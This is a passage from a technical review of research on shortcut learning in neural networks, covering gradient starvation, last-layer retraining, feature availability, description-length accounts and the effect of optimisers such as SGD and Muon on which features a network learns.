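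The heads were close to linear. When Morwani and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the decisions of the rich-regime heads, it agreed with 96.12% of them on binary Imagenette and 97.28% on Waterbirds. Full ImageNet is more informative because a linear classifier with 1,000 classes could depend on up to 999 directions. The heads depended mostly on 150 directions in the rich regime and 200 in the lazy one, though randomising the rest changed 13% and 18% of the predictions, respectively.

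Theorem 4.1 identifies a single feature only because its assumptions allow just one coordinate to be linearly separable. Suppose instead that 300 coordinates all equal γy in the training data but differ from one another in other data. For a given total weight, a hidden unit responds most strongly if it spreads the weight evenly over all 300, which raises the effective margin from γ to √300 γ, or about 17γ. The maximum-margin classifier would then have rank 1 and m = 300. The extreme directions of the function G also weight all 300 coordinates equally on these data. The pressure towards few directions can therefore produce a network that uses many features, provided they are all equally simple.

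The rank can also be higher than the number of features. If the label depends on how far a point in a plane lies from the centre, the distance is one feature, but a classifier needs both coordinates to compute it. The three directions on Waterbirds might carry one feature or several hundred. The accuracies also don't show whether those directions carry information about the bird, the background or both, because the experiment randomised directions rather than parts of the picture.

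Counting directions (k) instead of spurious features (m) can underestimate how many environments are needed. Suppose a classifier uses only the sum of two spurious features, each coded as ±1, so m is 2 and k is 1. In one environment the first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the second 80%, and in the other environment these figures are reversed. If the features are independent given the label, their sum has the same relation to the label in both environments, so an invariance-based method could not rule it out. Replacing m with k in the "m + 1" estimate would give two environments, which are not enough here. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires three for two spurious features.

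The measurements establish the narrower claim that, up to the errors in the table, a head's decisions depend on k weighted sums of its inputs. Nobody tried to prove that fewer directions would fail, so each k is a sufficient number of directions but not necessarily the smallest.

### Only the head was trained

These heads took their inputs from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Tench and English springer are both ImageNet classes, so the ResNet-50 had learned features that let its own linear final layer tell them apart. A new head could unsurprisingly do the same with one direction. "Simple" in this experiment means easy to read from the ResNet-50's 2,048 features, which may be very different from simple in terms of pixels.

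The 2,048 numbers are also not 2,048 separate features. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier measurements in which the outputs of a network's final feature layer occupied at most a tenth as many dimensions as the layer's width. If the same holds for this ResNet-50, the rank of 3 should be compared with about 200 dimensions or fewer.

Morwani and colleagues defend the design on practical grounds, since people often train a large network on plentiful data and then adapt it to a small dataset. In that setting, it matters which existing features the head picks up. They also trained heads with more layers. The effective rank still fell during training, but less in the early layers. They leave deeper networks as an open problem because there is no comparable description of the solutions that training reaches in them.

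An experiment by Tsoy and Konstantinov suggests what happens when the whole network learns. They trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the digit–photograph pairs, with digit and photograph always matching. At different points in training, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the photograph's class from the last layer, using pairs matched at random. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for the same kind of network trained on the photographs alone. With light regularisation, which penalises large weights, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the linear classifier needed weights roughly 50 times as large. Late in training, the network still carried some information about the photographs, but at a much smaller scale than its information about the digits.

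## Whether a shortcut stops the core feature from being learned: gradient starvation, the XOR model and last-layer retraining

A network can base every decision on a shortcut and still carry information about the core feature in its hidden layers. The ResNet-18 that Tsoy and Konstantinov trained on digits and photographs still weakly represented the photographs late in training. Retraining the last layer may be enough to make a network use a core feature that is present but has too little weight, but it can't help if the network never learned the feature.

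The randomisation test shows whether a network uses a feature. A network has learned a feature if a simple classifier can read it from the network's hidden layers better than from those of a similar network for which the feature was not useful in training. The comparison is necessary because hidden layers pass on some information about an image even when that information is not useful in training.

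### Gradient starvation

Networks that sort inputs into two classes are usually trained to minimise the logistic loss. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the network's output is f(x), the margin is u = y f(x). The margin is positive when the answer is right, and large when the network is also confident. The loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), and the size of its gradient with respect to the output is 1/(1 + e^u).

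| Margin u | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to this gradient and to the weight's effect on the output. An example at margin 5 therefore contributes about 1/75 as much to the weight update as it did at margin 0, no matter which feature produced the margin.

If x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y in every example, a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can separate the classes perfectly using either feature alone. If both weights start at zero, each training step adds three times as much to w₁ as to w₂. Since x₁ is also three times as large as x₂, it always supplies nine tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 5, x₁ has contributed 4.5 and x₂ only 0.5. Without x₁, the contribution of x₂ would have had to reach 5 to get the same loss. The gradient of the logistic loss never reaches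 zero, unlike that of the hinge loss in Shah and colleagues' proof, so w₂ keeps growing, but very slowly.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their version, the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. Their analysis makes strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary separates the classes.

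In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) train a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in the plane. When no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. Shifting the crescents slightly opens a gap just wide enough for a straight line, with a margin of 0.1. The network then separates the classes using only the horizontal coordinate, although the crescents have kept their shape, and its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation do not restore the curved boundary.

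They also prove a result for a simplified network in the lazy regime, where the output is a linear function of the weights. Training uses the logistic loss and weight decay, which penalises large weights. A feature here is a singular direction of the matrix that records how each weight affects the output on each training example, with signs adjusted for the labels. The singular value sᵢ measures the strength of feature i, and zᵢ* is the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

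dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2. Theorem 2 states that this happens if s₁ > s₂ and the features are slightly coupled, so that the same examples contain both. In a numerical check with two data points, Pezeshki and colleagues kept s₂ at 2 and raised s₁ from 2 to 6. The response to feature 1 rose and the response to feature 2 fell.

The theorem shows that the response is lower but not by how much, so it can still be well above zero. The features in the theorem are mathematical directions, which need not correspond to properties like colour or shape.

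Examples that contradict the shortcut work against starvation. If the shortcut gives an ordinary example a margin of 5, it gives a contradicting example a margin of −5. The gradient is 0.0067 for the ordinary example and 0.993 for the contradicting one, about 148 times as large. If 5% of the training examples contradict the shortcut, their combined gradient is 0.05 × 0.993 ≈ 0.050, compared with 0.95 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.006 for all the others. A small minority can therefore outweigh the rest of the data once the network has become confident in the shortcut.

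Another way to limit starvation is to keep the margins small. Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output. On Colored MNIST with the two training environments pooled, it reached 68.4% accuracy in the test environment, where colour usually indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training reached 23.7% and invariant risk minimisation reached 67.1%.

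The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour. On images with colour but no digit, it followed colour as consistently as the ordinarily trained network did, and both were right only 9.4% of the time. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues compare ordinary training to studying a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. Learning what the arrows mean is harmful only if it removes the reader's reason to learn chess.

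This result does not show that a single pooled environment is enough, because Pezeshki and colleagues chose every method's settings using the test environment, from which an experimenter can learn that colour is unreliable.

### An XOR core feature with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this competition from the start of training in a network that is not linear in its weights. Each input has d coordinates, all ±1:

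y = −x₁x₂ (core)
x₃ = y with probability 1 − λ, and −y with probability λ (spurious)
x₄, …, x_d = random signs

The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of x₁ and x₂, so neither predicts the label on its own. The spurious feature, x₃, is linear. The minority examples are those in which x₃ gives the wrong label, and λ is their share of the data. A network that outputs x₃ therefore misclassifies all the minority examples and no others.

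The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains both layers at once on the logistic loss. It sees new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any. The analysis tracks how much of each unit's weight lies on the core feature, on x₃ and on everything else. With η for the learning rate, training goes through three phases:

1. Phase Ia lasts about √(log d)/(η√d) steps. In each hidden unit, the weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that every unit pushes the prediction towards x₃.
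2. Phase Ib lasts about (log log d)/η steps, and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weight on the core feature can grow at a similar rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is x₃ on almost every input.
3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins, so growth on x₃ slows down. Growth on the core feature is suppressed by a factor of about e^(−γ), where γ is the average margin that the shortcut produces.

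In Phase Ib, the network has learned the core feature less well than the shortcut, but gradient starvation doesn't begin until Phase II, when the shortcut has reduced the gradient on most of the data.

Theorem 3.2 describes the network after at most about (log d)/η steps. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a large constant C,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C),
minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C).

As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. An earlier analysis showed that a similar network can learn the XOR in about this many steps when x₃ is uninformative. The shortcut therefore keeps the network from learning the XOR, which it would otherwise have learned by then. The theorem does not cover longer training.

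It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of minority examples must shrink to zero as the dimension grows. Any fixed share, however small, eventually violates this condition. Only the Phase II analysis needs it. In that phase, the growth of the weight on x₃ is proportional to

1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)),

which is zero when γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1 this is about 2.2. At larger margins the minority examples pull harder than the majority ones, and the weight on x₃ shrinks. The suppression of the core feature then stops increasing.

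LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence about what happens when λ stays constant. They simulated networks with d = 100 and ten hidden units. For large enough λ, the weight on x₃ rose and then fell, and several units learned the XOR at around step 500. The units split into a group that responded to the core feature and a group that responded to the shortcut, and the shortcut group persisted. In simulations with 50 units and larger values of λ, the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly, regardless of x₃, although some units still responded to x₃.

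They also calculate how long the core feature takes to catch up in an idealised model of a single unit. Write γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), and let w₀ be the weight on the core feature when the weight on x₃ has levelled off. The two weights become equal after about

log(√γ*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*η)

further steps. With w₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, that is about 250 steps for λ = 0.1, about 1,200 for λ = 0.01 and about 8,100 for λ = 0.001. On this account, the shortcut delays the core feature instead of excluding it, and the delay grows without limit as the minority share approaches zero. The calculation ignores the effect of the growing core feature on the margins, and nobody has yet proved a corresponding result for a whole network.

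The constant supply of new examples also matters, because a network with a fixed training set can memorise the minority examples. Once their loss is small, training on them no longer moves the network towards the core feature. This may have happened to Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, which fitted every Waterbirds training image but had low accuracy on the worst test group.

### Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds

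If ordinary training teaches a network the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the last layer should fix the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the ordinary way, replace its last layer with a new linear classifier, and fit only that classifier to a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

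For Waterbirds, they trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the usual training set, in which 5% of the images show a bird on the wrong kind of background. They then trained the new layer on validation images, using all the images from the smallest of the four groups and an equal number drawn at random from each of the others. They repeated the sampling and retraining ten times and averaged the resulting classifiers.

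Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had developed for this problem, reached 91.4% in the worst group but needs a group label for every training image.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a test without retraining. They trained a network on Waterbirds with no minority examples, then showed it the test birds on a plain grey background. It scored 94% in the worst group, almost as high as a network trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5%). On ordinary test images it scored 38.4%. Its output for a picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so it used both, but the background often outweighed the bird.

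But these networks had been trained on ImageNet before being trained on Waterbirds. The researchers therefore also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, and tried retraining the last layer of one trained only on ImageNet. They did the same for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. The percentages are worst-group accuracies before and after last-layer retraining.

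| Training of the ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

The ImageNet features alone are enough for 88.7% on Waterbirds. Without them, retraining gets the network to 53.9%, only slightly better than guessing. The Waterbirds result is therefore mostly evidence that a network can keep a core feature it already has, and we can infer little from it about whether a network can learn one when a shortcut is present.

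CelebA provides better evidence that networks learn the core feature despite the shortcut. A network trained only on CelebA reached 85.0%, well above the 73.1% reached using only ImageNet features. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to size, since Waterbirds has too few images to train a good network from scratch.

### Reading the core feature from the hidden layers

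Kirichenko and colleagues also used the kind of data on which Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias. The upper half of each image shows a zero or a one. The lower half determines the label and shows a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. The upper digit always corresponded to the label in Shah and colleagues' training images, while Kirichenko and colleagues used training sets in which it did so in 95%, 99% or 100% of images.

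The researchers trained a ResNet-20 from random starting weights. When the halves always matched in training, the network got every conflicting test image wrong, so it was classifying all of those images by the digit in the upper half. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to its last hidden layer to see whether it had also learned the lower half. As a control, they did the same with a network trained on the upper halves alone.

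| Lower half | Control | Halves always match | Halves match in 95% or 99% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% | better than control |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same as control | better than control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same as control | better than control |

The control, a network that had learned only about zeros and ones, did equally well on coats and dresses. An accuracy of around 92% on them therefore isn't evidence that a network learned about clothes while relying on digits. When the halves always matched, only the sevens and nines give evidence that the network learned the core feature.

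Even rare conflicting examples made a large difference. When they made up 1% of the training data, the linear classifier could predict all three core features almost as accurately as a network trained only on the lower halves. This fits the gradient starvation account, in which a few examples that contradict the shortcut have an outsized effect.

### Later tests of last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained this, but on four standard datasets collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. In neural collapse, the hidden representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority examples would dominate that average,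 and retraining on held-out examples, which would not have collapsed, could correct the bias.

The balance of groups in the held-out data was a better explanation. Retraining the last layer was no better than ordinary training when the held-out data had the same mixture of groups as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out groups were more balanced.

This also explains a method that appears to need no group information. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer on data drawn from the training distribution, giving more weight to examples the original network gets wrong. These examples come disproportionately from minority groups, so the weighting roughly balances the groups. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this implicit balancing.

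These findings are consistent with the claim that networks have core features they underuse, because balanced data can only help a linear classifier if the features it needs are already in its input. But the findings also show that someone or something still has to identify the examples that contradict the shortcut. The balanced dataset in Kirichenko and colleagues' method acts as an extra environment in which the background is unrelated to the label.

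*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that a single number in the final representation often mixes core and spurious information, so a linear classifier cannot increase the weight of one without the other. It traces this largely to global average pooling, which many image networks use to average each feature over all positions in the picture. This step combines information from the bird and the background, which occupy different positions, into the same average. A low score for a linear classifier on the last layer is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers lack the core feature.

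### Hierarchical simplicity bias

In the experiments so far, the shortcut alone was enough to predict the label for all or nearly all training examples. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested what happens when a simple feature only narrows the label from four options to two. Each input combines a photograph of an automobile, truck, cat or dog, which determines the label, with a digit that appears with only two of the four labels. The digit 1, for example, appears only with automobiles and cats.

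At test time, Du combined every kind of photograph with every digit. The network behaved like a decision tree, using the digit to narrow the possible labels and then the photograph to select one. It labelled 99.73% of inputs with the digit 1 as either automobile or cat. When the photograph in those inputs showed a dog, it labelled 99.00% of them as cat, the only animal left after the digit had ruled out "dog".

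Du measured how consistently the network used the photograph to choose between the two remaining labels, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The network scored 93.65%. When he reversed the roles, so that the digit alone determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it down, the network followed the digit and the score fell to 0.93%.

Only 49.24% of the network's answers were correct, but 96.83% correctly distinguished vehicles from animals in the photographs. A network trained on the photographs alone scored 87.75% and 98.30% on the same two measures. In training, the digit and the vehicle–animal distinction together were always enough to identify the label. Gradient starvation would explain why the network learned that distinction well but learned little about telling automobiles from trucks or cats from dogs.

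Du then retrained the last layer on data with the test distribution. Accuracy rose to 68.12%, still almost 20 points below the network trained on photographs alone. When the retrained network correctly told vehicles from animals, it also chose the right vehicle or animal about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is not far above the 61.4% in Kirichenko and colleagues' control for cars and trucks, although the two experiments used different networks and measures. The distinction within each category was at best partly present in the last layer.

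A network can thus learn only part of a core feature. In Du's design, what the photograph shows is a single feature, but the network learned the part of it that the digit did not predict and little of the rest.

### Whether the shortcut is all the network has

A network relies entirely on one shortcut, in both its decisions and its representation, when no training example contradicts the shortcut and the core feature is much harder to learn. Digits paired with cars and trucks are the clearest case, though the doubt about earlier layers still applies. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes the same situation in the limit, where the weights on the core feature hardly grow beyond their small starting values.

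The claim holds for the network's decisions but not for the features it learns if the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, as with sevens and nines, or if a few training examples contradict the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, with five classes and five colours, is an example of the second case. Colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data in which colour was uninformative.

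The claim is false in both respects on Waterbirds with the usual 5% of minority examples, because Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified far more of the worst group correctly than it could have from the background alone. Du's network also used two features to make its decisions, though one took priority.

The difference affects how to count m, the number of spurious features that a trained network uses. A randomisation test on the network's output counts the features that the current last layer uses. A new last layer can draw on everything the network has learned, which may include spurious features that the old one did not use. If the retraining data are balanced only for background, any other feature that still predicts the label in those data can gain weight, so m can rise even if every other layer is unchanged.

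## What decides which feature is preferred: availability, amount of data and optimiser

Counting linear pieces was enough to predict the shortcut in the slab datasets with one linear feature, but in most data the candidate features differ in several ways. One feature may predict the label more accurately, while another takes up more of the image or can be learned from fewer examples. Three controlled studies vary these properties one at a time, and also vary the network and the optimiser.

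### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generate each example from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Given the label y = ±1, each zᵢ follows a Gaussian with mean yμᵢ and variance 1. The feature's predictivity is

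ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ)) = ½[1 + erf(μᵢ/√2)].

A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network never sees z_s and z_c directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor αᵢ is the feature's amplification. Raising it has the same effect as copying the feature into more coordinates or widening its range. Availability also depends on nesting, ηᵢ, which is the number of random tanh layers that the researchers pass a feature through before adding it to the input. The more layers there are, the harder the feature is to recover. Neither amplification nor nesting changes ρᵢ.

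Relying on the shortcut to some extent can be correct, because two imperfect features together may predict better than one. In these experiments the two numbers have a covariance of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and it is right 90.7% of the time. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with this optimal classifier. They record the decisions ŷ (1 for positive, 0 for negative) on a grid of n = 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, and compute

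reliance score = (2/n) (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|),
shortcut bias = network's score − optimal classifier's score.

A network whose decisions depend only on the shortcut scores 1, and one whose decisions depend only on the core feature scores −1. Unlike the randomisation test, this score is unaffected by changes in the output that don't change the decision.

The standard network had eight layers and was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the network preferred the more amplified one. It also had a shortcut bias when the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 but its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that a network can prefer a less predictive feature if that feature is available enough.

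A network can have a positive shortcut bias and still rely more on the core feature. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the optimal classifier's reliance score is about −0.67, so a network relies more on the shortcut only if its bias exceeds 0.67.

With the same data, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. Networks with ReLU or tanh units also had a larger bias than networks with linear units, which were close to optimal. When the features were equally amplified but nested at different depths, networks preferred the less deeply nested one.

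Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer. Linear networks have no availability bias in this analysis. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut if

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, this happens once the amplification ratio exceeds about 1.24. But the proof assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The inequality therefore predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

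### Object size and image backgrounds

To test availability in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in random positions. The colour of the circle encoded the shortcut and the colour of the square encoded the core feature. They kept the square's area fixed and made the circle one to five times as large. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the bias remained even if the circle was less predictive than the square.

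This suggests one reason networks so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object. On versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. They infer that the background is more available than the bird.

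That inference comes from the trained network's behaviour, so it could not have been used to predict that behaviour. Changing the images is a better test. Networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when the background had patches deleted, was turned grey or had noise added. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet also responded to these changes. An experimenter can measure an object's size before training and use it to predict, at least roughly, which of two known features a network will favour.

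### Imbalanced groups

Linear networks can also end up depending on a shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data in which most examples form clusters that share the shortcut and a few form clusters that contradict it. Suppose the cluster means μₖ are at right angles to one another and every cluster has variance σ². If cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data, a linear network trained with squared error gives its direction a weight of size

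πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

Suppose one cluster has 95% of the data and another has 5%, and both means have length 1. When σ² is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33, and the network learns the larger cluster's direction about seven times as fast as the smaller cluster's. If σ² is zero, both weights are 1, so the imbalance has no effect on the final network.

Lim and colleagues point out that Hermann and colleagues' analysis assumes the variance is small, which removes this effect. The two results are compatible because the formula gives the weights of the linear function with the lowest squared error, and Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best linear classifier as bias. Imbalance can make reliance on a shortcut the best policy for the training distribution, while non-linear layers can add reliance that the data do not justify. Both kinds of reliance lower accuracy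 on the minority group.

Keeping the margins small may not prevent this. Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate the decision boundary under spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation.

### Simplicity as description length

Amplification and nesting don't explain why a network might change its preference when it gets more data. Marty and colleagues address this with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples whose inputs they already have. The sender first describes a predictor p, at a cost of L(p) bits, and then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which p assigns probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so the expected total is

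L(p) + N [H + D(p)].

H is the average uncertainty that would remain even with the true probabilities, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by using p instead. Since H is the same for every predictor, the best one minimises

L(p) + N · D(p).

The first term is a fixed cost for complexity, and the second grows with the amount of data. A complex core feature therefore becomes the better choice than a simple shortcut when

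N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

The following numbers are invented to show how this works. They include a third predictor, which uses a complex spurious cue and predicts the training labels perfectly.

| Predictor | Fixed cost (bits) | Extra bits per example | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 50,000 | Total, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 25,100 | 500,100 |
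| Core feature | 2,100 | 0.1 | 2,200 | **7,100** | 102,100 |
| Complex spurious cue | 22,100 | 0 | 22,100 | 22,100 | **22,100** |

The learner prefers the shortcut below 2,000/0.4 = 5,000 examples, the core feature between 5,000 and 20,000/0.1 = 200,000, and the complex cue above 200,000. Marty and colleagues call these two thresholds N_min and N_max.

There may be no range of dataset sizes in which the learner prefers the core feature. If the fixed part of the complex cue's code length were only 2,300 bits, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex cue at 4,400 examples.

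The same calculation applies to Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature, which gave no information about 10% of the examples. A predictor that used only this feature would need one extra bit for each of those examples, or 4,000 bits over the training set of 40,000. On this account, networks would keep using the linear feature if a slab took more than 4,000 additional bits to describe, and a larger training set should eventually make them switch to the slab.

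### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the account, Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training a network on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature predicts the label. At each size, they measure how much worse the network does on new examples than the fully trained network, and they add up these differences. A feature is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. L(p) therefore depends on the network and its training method as well as the feature.

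The images show handwritten digits, and the label indicates whether the digit is five or higher. The digit's colour also indicates the label, but red means "five or higher" in one environment and "below five" in the other. The last column of pixels contains a watermark, a pattern drawn from a separate set for each environment.

In the first experiment, colour alone gives the right label 75% of the time, because one environment supplies 75% of the data. The digit always gives the right label, and there is no informative watermark. A small fully connected network relied on colour when it had little data and on the digit when it had more.

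The account also predicts how the switching point moves. A predictor that uses a colour rule needs 0.81 extra bits per example if the rule is correct 75% of the time, but only 0.14 if it is correct 98% of the time. If the number of bits needed to describe each predictor stays the same, the network needs nearly six times as much data to stop using the 98% rule. More diverse environments weaken the pooled relation between colour and label, so they reduce the amount of data needed.

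In the second experiment, both environments supply equal amounts of data, so colour alone is useless. Because 15% of the labels are flipped, the digit alone gives at most 85% accuracy. But colour follows the flipped label, so a network that identifies the environment from the watermark, which requires memorising 100 patterns, can interpret the colour and get every label right. The network relied mainly on the digit at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark and colour when it had more data.

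Across many versions of the two experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making the watermark more complex delayed the second switch, as the formula implies. These results are good evidence for the account in small networks and artificial images. Estimating each description length requires training many networks from scratch, which Marty and colleagues give as their reason for not testing larger networks.

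### Protection by simplicity can lapse

These results complicate the claim that a network ignores most spurious features because they are too complex. A network that ignores a complex cue at 10,000 examples may learn it at a million. More data from the same environments can first stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut and later lead it to rely on a complex one.

Invariance-based learning would not necessarily prevent the second switch. The predictor that combines watermark and colour is always right in both training environments, so it satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimisation. Adding a third environment with its own watermarks would not rule out this predictor, but would only give the network more patterns to memorise. The predictor would still fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

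In the theory, each candidate predictor uses a separate set of features, so the theory predicts an abrupt switch from one to another. Real networks instead changed gradually and used both near the switching point, which matters for estimating m. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that when several features are partly predictive, the best predictor may combine many of them. In principle, one could use their theory to compare such combinations, but 20 features have more than a million possible subsets.

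### Learning in sequence with SGD, evenly with Muon

The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare SGD with Muon, the optimiser that Yunis tried on pairs of digits and vehicles. SGD changes a weight matrix in proportion to its gradient. Muon sets all the gradient's non-zero singular values to approximately one, so weak directions get steps about as large as strong ones.

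The effect is easiest to see in a linear network with two layers and very small starting weights. Let sₖ be the strength of the relation between inputs and outputs along direction k, and let σₖ be how much of it the network has learned. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

dσₖ/dt = 2σₖ(sₖ − σₖ).

Growth is proportional to σₖ itself, so each direction starts slowly and then grows exponentially, at a rate set by sₖ. Suppose two directions have strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. At time 1.5, the network has learned 98% of the stronger one and 2% of the weaker one. With a simplified version of Muon, and starting from almost zero,

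σₖ(t) = min(t², sₖ).

Both directions now grow at the same speed. The network finishes learning the weaker one at time 1, when it has learned only a quarter of the stronger one.

With enough time, both methods reach the same solution in this linear problem. In a classifier, however, the order in which features are learned can have lasting effects because of gradient starvation.

### A spurious pixel

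Dragutinović and colleagues tested the same idea on a small convolutional network. Every training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. After training, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit and checked whether the network's prediction matched the handwritten digit or the pixel.

At the standard brightness, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The difference persisted when training continued for 100 epochs instead of 10. A linear classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the choice of optimiser changed how much weight the network gave each feature, not whether it learned them.

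SGD was more accurate than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel had been faint in training, but less accurate when it had been bright. The ranking also reversed with brightness when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, this time on images where the pixel and digit conflicted. These comparisons use each network's best accuracy at any point in training, which an experimenter could identify only with test images that break the shortcut.

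Making the pixel brighter amplifies it as a feature. SGD concentrates on the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel. A simplicity measure based on linear pieces would not have predicted that brightness matters, because the pixel's position separates the digits with linear boundaries at any brightness. By that measure, the pixel is the simpler feature even when SGD prefers the digit.

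These findings qualify earlier claims that optimisers with less simplicity bias cope better with spurious features. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On clusters of artificial data, gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also generalised better on several datasets with spurious correlations. However, Adam did worse than SGD in the experiment with the faint pixel.

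Yunis's result with Muon showed that learning features evenly does not guarantee that a network will use a complex one. Adam does not remove the preference for available features either, since Hermann and colleagues used it to train the ResNet-18 that favoured the larger circle.

The optimiser can also change how many directions a network uses. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 pairs. Networks trained with SGD and with simplified Muon both learned those 14 pairs perfectly. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about four, the true dimension of the task, and the network also handled the other 35 pairs. The Muon network had a much higher effective rank and failed on them.

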